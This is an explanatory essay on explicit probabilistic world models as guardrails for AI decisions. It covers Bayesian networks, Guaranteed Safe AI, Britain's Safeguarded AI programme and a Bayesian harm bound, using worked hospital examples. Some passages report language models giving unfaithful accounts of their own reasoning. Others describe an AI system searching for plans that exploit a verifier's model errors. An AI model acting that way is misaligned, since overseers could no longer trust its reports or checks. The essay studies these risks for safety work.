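# Can explicit probabilistic world models make AI decisions verifiable and overseeable?

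## Background: probabilistic world models, verification and oversight

A world model describes how the world works and can be used to predict what would probably happen if someone took a given action. It is *explicit* when its variables, links and probabilities are written down so that people or programs can inspect them. The knowledge in today's leading AI systems is instead stored in the weights of a neural network, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some researchers therefore propose that a powerful network suggest actions while a separate explicit model estimates how likely each action is to cause harm. A guardrail would then block any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. *AI and World Models* (2026) justifies such designs in general on the grounds that a safety argument has to rest on the whole system of network and outer controls, not on the network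 itself.

Engineers and doctors built explicit probabilistic models for decades before this proposal, so there is a record of what building them required, what people could prove with them and how they failed.

### Why a neural network is hard to check

Developers choose how a neural network learns but not what it learns, so they can print every weight and intermediate value and still be unable to say why it recommended one drug over another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out such reasons from a network's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes obstacles they face. Single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, so they can't be treated as variables with one meaning each. Researchers may find one internal pathway that contributes to a behaviour and miss others. Most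 methods for tracing a computation deal with one output token (a word or part of a word) at a time, while complex behaviour spans many tokens. The paper treats these obstacles as unfinished research rather than a fundamental barrier.

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence against treating that text as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found ordinary addition working alongside something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When they asked the model how it did the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits and left out the lookup. In another experiment, researchers put an answer in the prompt as a hint. Claude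 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These are old models, and some critics think hint tests overstate the problem. Still, 14 of the 35 medical AI papers from 2024 and 2025 in the paper's sample based central claims on treating chain of thought as a true account of the model's reasoning.

Testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*). Some properties of neural networks can be proved, but only within narrow limits. At the 2026 neural-network verification competition, the largest network had 138 million parameters, and the statements to prove or refute concerned whether small changes to an image's pixels could change its label (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The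 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A benchmark for vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, used cut-down networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

Most of these statements relate a network's inputs to its outputs and contain nothing about harm. In one benchmark that did concern the physical world, the task was to prove that a controller keeps a small drone stable. This required a model of the drone's dynamics, which the benchmark supplied as a second small network that approximates them. A proof applies to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate. Even a proof about a neural network therefore needs a world model if it is to cover the consequences of the network's outputs.

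### A prescription as a Bayesian network

The standard form of explicit probabilistic model is the Bayesian network. As Heckerman (1996) defines it in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, it consists of a graph, in which arrows join variables without ever forming a loop, and a table for each variable. The table holds the variable's probabilities given its parents, the variables that point to it. Multiplying the right entry from every table gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

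P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

With the formula, a network of thirty yes-or-no variables, none with more than three parents, needs at most 240 entries, whereas a full table needs more than a billion. The saving comes from the missing arrows, each of which is a claim that one variable has no direct bearing on another.

Take an AI system that proposes a drug for a hospital patient (the numbers here are invented). The model has four variables: whether the patient is allergic to the drug, the result of an allergy test, whether the patient gets the drug, and whether the patient comes to harm. Arrows run from allergy to test result, from allergy to harm and from drug to harm. One patient in twenty has the allergy, so P(allergy) = 0.05. The drug harms 40% of allergic patients and one in a thousand of the rest, so P(harm | drug, allergy) = 0.4 and P(harm | drug, no allergy) = 0.001. For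 a patient who has had no test,

P(harm | drug) = 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1%. The hospital also needs a safety specification, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. Let it tolerate a 0.5% risk of harm. The guardrail blocks the drug.

Now the patient takes the test. It has a sensitivity of 0.9 (it detects 90% of allergies) and a specificity of 0.95 (it clears 95% of people without one), and the result is negative. Bayes' rule turns the prior, the probability before the evidence, into the posterior, the probability after it:

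P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

An allergic patient tests negative with probability 0.1, and any other patient with probability 0.95. So

P(allergy | negative) = (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0055

With this figure in place of 0.05, the probability of harm falls to about 0.32% and the guardrail allows the drug. A positive result would have raised the probability of harm to nearly 20%. Computing such probabilities from a model and observations is called inference. It takes two lines of arithmetic here, but it can become intractable in large networks with many interlocking paths.

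Unlike a neural network, an explicit probabilistic model has a separate, labelled entry for every assumption behind its recommendation. A doctor who thinks the drug harms more than one in a thousand non-allergic patients can change that entry and see whether the decision changes.

### Observing and intervening

The 2.1% figure is the risk of harm when somebody *gives* the drug to an untested patient. It can differ from the rate of harm among patients who *received* the drug in the past, because doctors ask about allergies before they prescribe. If 80% of patients without the allergy got the drug in earlier years, but only 4% of those with it did, then about 0.26% of the recipients were allergic and about 0.2% came to harm. A guardrail that used the 0.2% rate from accurate records of these patients would allow the drug for an untested patient, whose actual risk is ten times higher.

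Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, marks the difference with an operator, do(x), for an intervention that sets a variable from outside. In the graph, the past prescribing habit is an extra arrow from allergy to drug, with its own table P(drug | allergy). To compute the effect of an intervention, one strikes out the table of the variable that one is setting, fixes its value and leaves all the other tables alone:

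P(harm | do(drug)) = P(allergy) × P(harm | drug, allergy) + P(no allergy) × P(harm | drug, no allergy)

The doctors' habits no longer affect the answer, which is 2.1% again. A model that supports this operation is a causal model. A guardrail needs a causal model because an AI system intervenes when it acts.

Causal models require assumptions that observation cannot settle. Pearl points out that a table of how often symptoms and diseases occur together does not show whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. One can often test the joint consequences of a set of causal assumptions against data, but confirming any single assumption requires an experiment. Collecting more data tends to reduce the influence of a mistaken prior, but a mistaken causal assumption continues to have a substantial influence however large the sample.

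### Where the arrows and numbers come from

A model's structure and probabilities can come from experts or from data. Getting them from experts is called elicitation. Heckerman advises drawing arrows from causes to their immediate effects, since people readily make causal claims. With data, an algorithm can estimate the probability tables or even the graph. Many projects use both sources. *Choosing the right treatment*, a study that combined clinicians' knowledge with data-driven predictions, lists data, the medical literature and human experts as possible sources of the probabilities.

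Bayes' rule combines expert estimates with data. Suppose a specialist's estimate of 5% for the allergy carries as much weight as data from 100 patients, 5 of them allergic, and the hospital then finds 40 allergies among 400 new patients. In the scheme Heckerman describes, the counts are added, so the estimate becomes (5 + 40) / (100 + 400) = 9%. This raises the risk after a negative test from 0.32% to 0.51%, and the guardrail now blocks the drug. Heckerman remarks that decisions are mostly insensitive to small variations in the probabilities. They are sensitive close to a threshold, though, and varying each number shows whether the decision changes.

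Learning a network from data has its own problems, as *Clinical decision support models for oropharyngeal cancer treatment* shows for throat cancer. A variable's probability table grows exponentially with the number of its parents (ten yes-or-no parents already mean 1,024 cases), and the hospital's records were too sparse and unstructured to fill such tables. A graph that an algorithm fits to data also may not agree with clinical guidelines, and the researchers concluded that this kept learned structures out of routine use. The algorithm provides only a measure of fit for each arrow, so someone else has to supply the reason that an expert could have given when drawing it.

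Some situations do not suit a fixed graph, such as when a patient may take any number of other medicines. Modellers then use a probabilistic program, a computer program that includes random choices. It can represent such cases but is harder to understand at a glance than a graph.

### What the model leaves out

Suppose the patient with the negative test also takes a second drug, and the two drugs together harm one patient in ten, whether or not they have the allergy. The model has no variable for the second drug, so the computed risk is still 0.32% and the guardrail still allows the prescription. Anyone who repeats the arithmetic will get the same result, but the true risk is at least 10%.

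Changing the numbers can't fix this. Raising the figure for harm to an average over all patients would make it too high for most of them and far too low for those on the second drug. This problem is called misspecification, which means that no hypothesis the model can express is true of the world, and it can happen even when the modellers are careful. *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support* describes a network that researchers built from clinicians' judgements. It performed well on several conditions but lacked some risk factors known from the literature, because the clinicians had either not named them or ranked them too low. The study also notes that modellers have to limit variables and links to keep a network computable, so they may leave out things that a clinician would normally consider.

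So there are three separate questions to ask about the prescription. Is the calculation right? Is the model right? Can a person tell?

A verifier checks whether the calculation is right, using a procedure that tests whether a system meets its specification relative to the world model. From here on, a decision is *verifiable* if it can be checked this way by proof or calculation. The prescription was verifiable, and it passed the check. Dalrymple and colleagues, whose architecture combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, include the phrase "with respect to the world model" in their definition of a guarantee.

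Checking whether the model is right requires evidence from outside it. One test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom the model assigns a risk of 0.32%, about three in a thousand should come to harm. If 2% of them take the second drug, the true figure is about five in a thousand, but the hospital would have to treat several thousand patients to distinguish this difference from chance. This test is no use for a disaster that must not happen even once. Good average predictions are also weak evidence of safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, argues that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish a world model's safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

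A decision is *overseeable* if people can understand its grounds, notice when those grounds are wrong, and correct them. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes being able to stay attentive), and fitting intentions. A pharmacist who looks at the four-variable graph may see within a minute that other medicines are missing from it. That helps only if the pharmacist knows of the interaction, has time to look, and has the authority to stop the prescription. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that making overseers responsible without giving them such means creates an illusion of control.

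The EU's AI Act makes a similar demand in its oversight rule, *Article 14* (European Commission). The rule requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. The Act applies only in part so far and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

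A decision can easily be verifiable but not overseeable. For example, a program can check a proof about a model with a million variables, but no human overseer will ever read a model that large. It may not be possible to simplify the model, or an explanation of it, enough for people to read. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that an AI system that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both interpretable to humans and completely faithful to its behaviour. The theorem concerns explanations of AI systems, but a similar trade-off between brevity and completeness probably applies to explicit models of a complicated world.

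Gaps are hard to see even in a readable model. In the spinal study, the researchers asked the experts who validated the network to name missing factors, but the experts did not agree on any.

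## The Guaranteed Safe AI framework and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Guaranteed Safe AI, a much more ambitious proposal, has the same three parts as the hospital guardrail. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of seventeen that included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued that developers of powerful AI should have to show, by proof or calculation, that their systems keep the risk of harm below an agreed limit. The same year, a British government agency began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple, to build the tools for this approach. The programme has since dropped much of its original plan.

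### What the verifier receives and returns

The process starts with an output from an AI system, such as a drug order, a piece of code or a plan for running a power station. The safety specification can refer only to things in the world model. If the model has no variable for the kidneys, the specification can't forbid kidney damage. The verifier takes the output, the model and the specification, and tries to establish that

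P(harm | do(output)) ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerated risk and the probability comes from the model. If the verifier succeeds, it returns a certificate that others can recheck, and the output goes ahead. The network that produced the output can stay as unreadable as before, because the certificate concerns only the output and its consequences.

The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI has two further requirements. The limit on risk should reflect what society will accept, ideally after public deliberation. The model should cover every future effect of the AI system that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err towards overstating what could happen. In the prescription example, the model would have to cover every route from the drug to harm, including the interaction with a second drug that the four-variable graph lacked.

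A guarantee can take several forms. A formal proof covers all inputs. For example, it could show that whatever a patient's record contains, the system never orders a drug whose risk in the model exceeds 0.5%. A sound upper bound is a number that the exact risk in the model cannot exceed. The bound may be too high, so a verifier that can only establish "at most 0.6%" will block some drugs that meet the 0.5% limit, but it will never pass one that exceeds it. The weakest form is an estimate that converges on the right answer with more computation but may be too high or too low when the computation stops.

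The difference matters close to a threshold, as when the hospital's new records brought the risk to 0.51%. If the verifier had simulated 1,000 patients from that model and counted the harmed ones, about 60% of the time it would have counted five or fewer and allowed the drug. Even with a million simulated patients, the chance of a wrong decision would be about 6%.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to Level 10, and put inference that merely converges at Level 6. They say strong guarantees need Level 8 or above, where the error after a finite amount of computing has a known limit. Their definition is therefore looser than their own standard for strong safety. At Level 10, the proof is short enough for people to read. They consider this unnecessary for formal proofs, since people need to trust only the program that checks the proof, which can be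 a few hundred lines long. Nobody can check the world model in the same way, because no program can determine whether it is true of the patients.

### Six levels of world model

The framework sorts world models by how much safety they would provide if they were built successfully. The hospital examples here are illustrations.

| Level | World model | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | A network recommends drugs after training on past records |
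| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A second network predicts how the patient will fare |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by seeing whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made | The generator should find the published account of the allergy plausible |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have fully audited | The four-variable graph, once pharmacists have gone through every arrow and number |
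| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | The drug's effects, derived from chemistry and ultimately from physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | The software never issues a dose above the maximum on the label, whoever the patient is |

Audited causal models are at Level 3. Level 5 is stronger, but the only specifications that hold in every possible world are about the system's own behaviour. For example, a limit on the printed dose does not establish whether the dose harms anyone. Level 4 would suit a sensor or a lock better than a patient. For medicine, and for most decisions that involve people, Level 3 is probably the highest level anyone can aim for at present.

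Dalrymple and colleagues are not quite consistent about hand-built models. They write that these would reach Level 4 or 5, and mention epidemic simulators among the models that scientists build. But nobody derives an epidemic simulator from the laws of physics, so by their own definitions such a simulator belongs at Level 3 at best. They place the learned models that Bengio favours mostly at Level 2, and programs written by language models anywhere from Level 2 to 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the code.

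The "fully audited" condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because experts can check every entry in a model and still overlook a variable the model omits, as happened with the spinal network.

### Treating people as a set of possibilities

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, since a model that good would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence. They propose to leave human choices unpredicted. The modeller writes down a set B of things that a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them:

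P(harm | do(output), b) ≤ δ for every behaviour b in B

Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. It keeps the model small enough to read, and no choice within the set can invalidate the guarantee.

Nondeterminism can also make the guardrail useless. Suppose the hospital adds the second drug to its model but can't tell which patients take it at home. The verifier has to assume the worst case, a 10% risk of harm, so it blocks the prescription for everybody, including the great majority who take nothing else. The hospital could ask each patient and remove the second drug from the set of possibilities for those who say no, but the guarantee would then depend on patients answering honestly and accurately.

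The method works well when a system can withstand everything in the set. Engineers can design a firewall to cope with any sequence of bytes an attacker might send, and a grid controller to cope with any demand between two limits. The method works badly for a chatbot, because a reader could do something harmful with almost any answer. The verifier would have to reject nearly every answer unless the modeller left those harmful uses out of the set. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a robust definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed world model.

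### The discount for an imperfect model

Every model will be wrong somewhere, and the framework includes a simple way to allow for this. Suppose a proof establishes that a system meets its specification for n steps relative to the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the system meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

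If the model is wrong once in 10,000 steps (ε = 0.0001), the guarantee is 99% over 100 steps but falls to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, over 10,000 steps. A controller that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in under three hours. To keep the guarantee at 99% over that many steps, the model could be wrong only about once in a million steps.

The 37% is a minimum, because many errors in a model do no harm. But the factors can be multiplied only if the limit ε holds at each step *given* that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors could be spread so that exactly one always occurs somewhere in the 10,000 steps, and then the guaranteed minimum is zero.

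Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a short period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but they don't by themselves make a long run safer, because a hundred periods of 100 steps are still 10,000 steps. Any added safety has to come from what people learn about the model between periods.

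The hardest part is estimating ε. If 2% of patients take the second drug, the prescription model is wrong for those patients, and the chance that it is right for 100 patients in a row is only about 13%. The modellers who left the drug out would have based ε on the errors they knew about, so they had no reason to set it at 2%. The formula weakens the guarantee according to how unreliable the model is estimated to be, but that estimate needs evidence from outside the model, and there is very little such evidence for rare disasters.

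### Is the problem solved or only moved?

The best-known objection comes from Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks the framework has taken the problem of safety and "just moved it around a bit". Whoever presents a proof must still convince others that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to spend their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and explaining why each item would or wouldn't be a problem.

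The talk's example is DNA synthesis. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the framework's seventeen proponents, had earlier proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to verify formally that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology, given that biologists do not yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues list a similar application, for which the world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". For an automated doctor, it is "a model of the human body" and of the patient's environment. Each of these models would have to cover a whole science, large parts of which don't exist yet.

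A more modest version is feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Engineers could prove that a machine refuses every sequence on a list, which would be useful. Whoever writes the list would still have to decide which sequences are dangerous. Specialists can work on that problem, but the proof would not cover any dangerous sequence left off the list.

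Even a perfect account of the laws of nature would leave two practical difficulties. First, a model also needs the present state of the world, and no one can measure more than a small part of the state of a human body. Second, a certificate describes a particular machine, so someone has to establish that the machine in use is the one described, with the same chips and no hidden changes.

The Guaranteed Safe AI framework doesn't require proofs about the weights of the network that proposes actions. One of the arguments in Hatfield-Dodds's talk, that even a small language model has far too many weights for today's verification tools, is therefore true but not an objection to the framework.

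Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The most surprising is that an AI system able to seize control from people would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible wherever AI is that dangerous. At most, this shows that some accurate model can exist, perhaps in the weights of a neural network. It doesn't show that people could have an explicit model to audit, and the same researchers doubt that they could have one of human behaviour. The argument also doesn't apply to accidents, because a system can do great harm by predicting badly.

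Their main reply is that the objection applies to every approach to safety. Any safety case relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outsiders can challenge them. This is right as far as it goes. A hospital that relies on a clinical trial assumes that future patients will resemble those in the trial, but it may never write that assumption down.

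But some approaches need to assume much less than others. A trial can measure how often a drug harms people without anyone knowing how the drug works, whereas deducing the same figure from a model of the body would take knowledge that nobody has. Threat modelling also puts assumptions in writing, but a formal model lets people calculate what follows from them, as when the new allergy rate changed the hospital's decision. This is an advantage when the model includes the important variables. However, modellers can make explicit only the assumptions they know they are making. The hospital's model, for example, assumed that patients take no other medicine, though nobody had decided to assume this.

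Dalrymple and colleagues also draw on the history of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory eventually brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of explicit models, but an AI system can exploit a model's errors in a way that traffic on a bridge does not. If the system tries thousands of plans until one passes the verifier, it may well settle on a plan whose risk the model understates, because such plans pass most easily.

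The framework's last safeguard is a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions while the system runs. If they diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over. The verifier then only has to show that the main controller never leaves the region from which the backup can recover. This works well for a power grid, where voltage and frequency usually drift before equipment fails. It does little for the patient on two drugs, because the first unusual observation is the harm itself.

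The objection is therefore strong for medicine, persuasion and new organisms, but weak for systems that engineers have designed to be predictable. Britain's programme aimed to show how far the framework could be applied beyond such systems.

### The £59 million programme and its change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government body that funds research with uncertain but potentially large returns. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, describes the original aims. The programme was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a verifier of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues described.

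An archived version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the plan. Twenty-two theory projects, many of them in category theory (the mathematics of how structures combine), would define a language in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications and certificates. The language had to handle both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. In the programme's machine-learning area, ARIA would award £18 million to a single non-profit to train AI for the gatekeeper workflow. Other teams would apply the gatekeeper to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. By April 2025 nine teams had funding for applications, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

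In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than expected, so the skills that the £18 million was meant to produce would probably arrive soon without it. When Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would most likely select none of the applicants, its technology chief asked why they didn't just stop. ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling and widened the scope of that work from controlling physical systems to a general toolkit for mathematical assurance.

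ARIA then dropped a second call for application projects in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical equipment, but let the existing projects finish. It had wanted to demonstrate a way to deploy AI with far less risk than a general-purpose chat service. That plan rested partly on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes as falsified. Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

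According to Ammann's thesis, timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient to AI, beginning with cybersecurity. This work is urgent because AI has made attacks on software cheaper, and formal proof has already been used successfully in the field. Under HACMS, an American defence research programme, engineers built formally verified flight software, some of it for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers could not break.

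ARIA did not cite a failed attempt to model an energy network or a clinical trial as a reason for changing course, so the change is weak evidence about whether world models of such systems can be good enough. It is stronger evidence about the route to adoption, because developers released powerful general models without waiting for gatekeepers, much as Hatfield-Dodds had predicted in arguing that a restricted alternative to general AI would be uncompetitive. The new focus also avoids the hardest part of the framework, because attackers who work through software can only send inputs, and a modeller can include every possible input in the set B.

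Ammann writes in the thesis that researchers may have to shift the target of verification "from correctness to consistency" when they model climate, epidemics, ecology and the economy, where evidence comes in many forms and the causal structure is uncertain. The aim in these fields is to make scientific models easier to audit and combine, and Ammann explicitly excludes certified autonomy. Checking consistency is useful when, for example, two teams join their models of an epidemic, because a program can detect that the models assume different infection rates. But a guardrail on actions needs a model that is correct about their consequences. The four-variable prescription model was entirely consistent, and it still approved a dangerous prescription.

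The programme has produced few results so far on whether explicit world models make AI decisions verifiable and overseeable. SAILS, the applications project that ARIA describes most fully, concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses. It is now developing products with industrial partners, but ARIA gives no figures for costs saved or medicines delivered. The interviews suggest that much of the effort goes into learning how the supply chain works, which the team had to do before anyone could verify a decision.

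By late November 2026 ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects to share £22 million, with targets ranging from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and an independent group attacks what they produce in each cycle. ARIA asks for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". The attacks will test those assumptions as well as the code, and should provide evidence within a year or two of how well this kind of world model works in practice.

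### Cheap proofs and the world model

When the framework appeared, one of the main reasons to doubt it was the amount of work needed to produce proofs. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) gives the standard example of seL4, the small core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

AI has since made formal verification easier. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof performed at the level of a silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Ammann reports that on a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression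 library found in almost every computer, in Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project so far. The company's researchers and the verification firm Theorem had Claude write proofs that the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries has certain security properties. The work also exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

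Finding a proof is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. The benefit to a guardrail depends on how much of the world the proof has to cover.

A proof of an Olympiad problem needs no model of the physical world because the problem is pure mathematics, but a proof about software needs a small one. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers everything a Linux program does when it runs on an x86 processor, the usual kind in servers and many laptops. The model mostly describes the processor's instruction set, which processor makers document and engineers can test. Because the proof is about the machine code itself, it holds even if the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, has bugs.

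Even a model of a world this small can be incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs were sound, but they relied on models that did not include the physics of the chip.

In the hospital example, a proof that took no time or effort would change very little. The model lacked a fact about medicine, and no theorem prover can derive a fact about a variable the model leaves out. Someone has to think to ask about the second drug, and then collect data on how often the two drugs together cause harm.

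Making proofs easier to produce indirectly helps improve the model. When a pharmacist corrects the model, the hospital can verify all its rules again the same day, whereas before it might have delayed the correction because verification took so much work. Modellers can also build larger models and include a wider range of human behaviour than they could when every added case meant months of work. AI tools can search a model for odd consequences and show them to an expert, and the ARIA programme is funding such tools.

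The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that when AI writes the formal model as well as the proof, the model can be correct and still be very hard to prove anything about, because whoever writes it has to make choices with the prover in mind.

Easier proofs also change what people have to check. They don't need to read 180 million lines, provided the checking program is sound, but they do have to read the specification and the assumptions about the world. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on these as proofs multiply, and writes that getting them right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

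## A Bayesian guardrail that bounds the probability of harm

The available evidence often fits more than one world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail for this situation. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of a set of candidate models, called theories, as data come in. It blocks an action if the probability of harm is too high under any theory that is still plausible. In the terms of Guaranteed Safe AI, the theories make up the world model and the guardrail is the verifier.

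The "oracle" in the title *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* is an ideal machine that computes these probabilities exactly. The paper assumes that one exists and works out what people could prove with it. In a forum post with the same title, one of its co-authors agrees that getting the oracle is probably the hard part, and describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than "a formal proof of safety".

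### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people, each with a theory of the world. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, the others can outvote a correct member who foresees a disaster. If it always follows its most pessimistic member, it will never underestimate the risk, but one member with a far-fetched theory can veto everything. Bengio and colleagues compromise by giving a veto only to members whose theories are plausible enough given the data.

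Suppose a hospital has three theories about a new drug (the numbers are invented). Each theory gives a probability for H, a yes-or-no variable for whether harm occurs.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.3 |

The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is

0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.3 ≈ 0.018

or 1.8%. If the hospital tolerates a risk of 2%, a guardrail that uses the average allows the drug. But if theory C is true, the patient's risk is 30%.

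To decide which theories get a veto, the guardrail ranks them from most to least probable. Theory i belongs to the plausible set if

P(i | data) ≥ α × (total posterior of theory i and all theories ranked above it)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Theory A always qualifies. Theory B has 0.25 out of 0.95, or 26%, and theory C has 5% of the whole. With α = 0.1 the plausible set contains A and B, and the highest probability of harm in it is 1%. With α = 0.04 it contains C as well, and the figure jumps to 30%.

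The rule was meant to be cautious, but its 1% is lower than the average because it ignored theory C, which accounts for most of the average risk. The choice of α is therefore crucial, and the paper's main theorem gives an upper limit for it.

### The theorem and why it holds

Let i* be the true theory and P(i*) its prior. Let δ be the chance of failure that the designer is willing to accept. The theorem (Proposition 4.5) says that if

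α < δ × P(i*)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(H | action, i*) ≤ the highest P(H | action, i) among plausible theories i

at every point in time and for every action. The observations may depend on one another and on what the agent did earlier.

If each of the three theories has a prior of 1/3 and the hospital accepts δ = 0.1, α must be below 0.033. Theory C is then in the plausible set, the bound is 30%, and the guardrail blocks the drug. Here δ is the 10% chance that the bound will ever be too low, which is separate from the 2% risk of harm that the hospital tolerates for each prescription.

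The bound can fail only if the true theory drops out of the plausible set. To show that this is unlikely, the proof follows the inverse of the true theory's posterior, 1 / P(i* | data). Say the true theory and one rival both have a posterior of 0.5, so the inverse is 2. The true theory gives the next patient a 90% chance of recovery, and the rival gives 50%. If the patient recovers, the true theory's posterior rises to 0.64 and the inverse falls to 1.556. If not, the posterior falls to 0.17 and the inverse rises to 6. Patients really do recover 90% of the time, so the expected value of the inverse after the observation is

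0.9 × 1.556 + 0.1 × 6 ≈ 2

which is where it started. The same cancellation works for any set of theories and any observation. Mathematicians call a process a supermartingale if its expected next value is never above its present value. By an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, a supermartingale that is never negative has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value.

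Setting k = 1/δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior (Proposition 4.2). Since α is smaller than this bound and the total in the definition of the plausible set is at most 1, the true theory stays in the set (Proposition 4.4). The highest estimate in the set is therefore at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

No tighter bound on the posterior holds in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which one possible first observation has probability δ under the true theory and is certain under a rival, after which the two theories make identical predictions. If that observation occurs, the true theory's posterior probability falls and never recovers.

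The paper also gives a cruder general bound (Proposition 4.3). It is the largest product of a theory's posterior and its probability of harm, divided by δ × P(i*). For the new drug this gives 0.015 / 0.033, or 45%, and in other cases it can exceed 100%.

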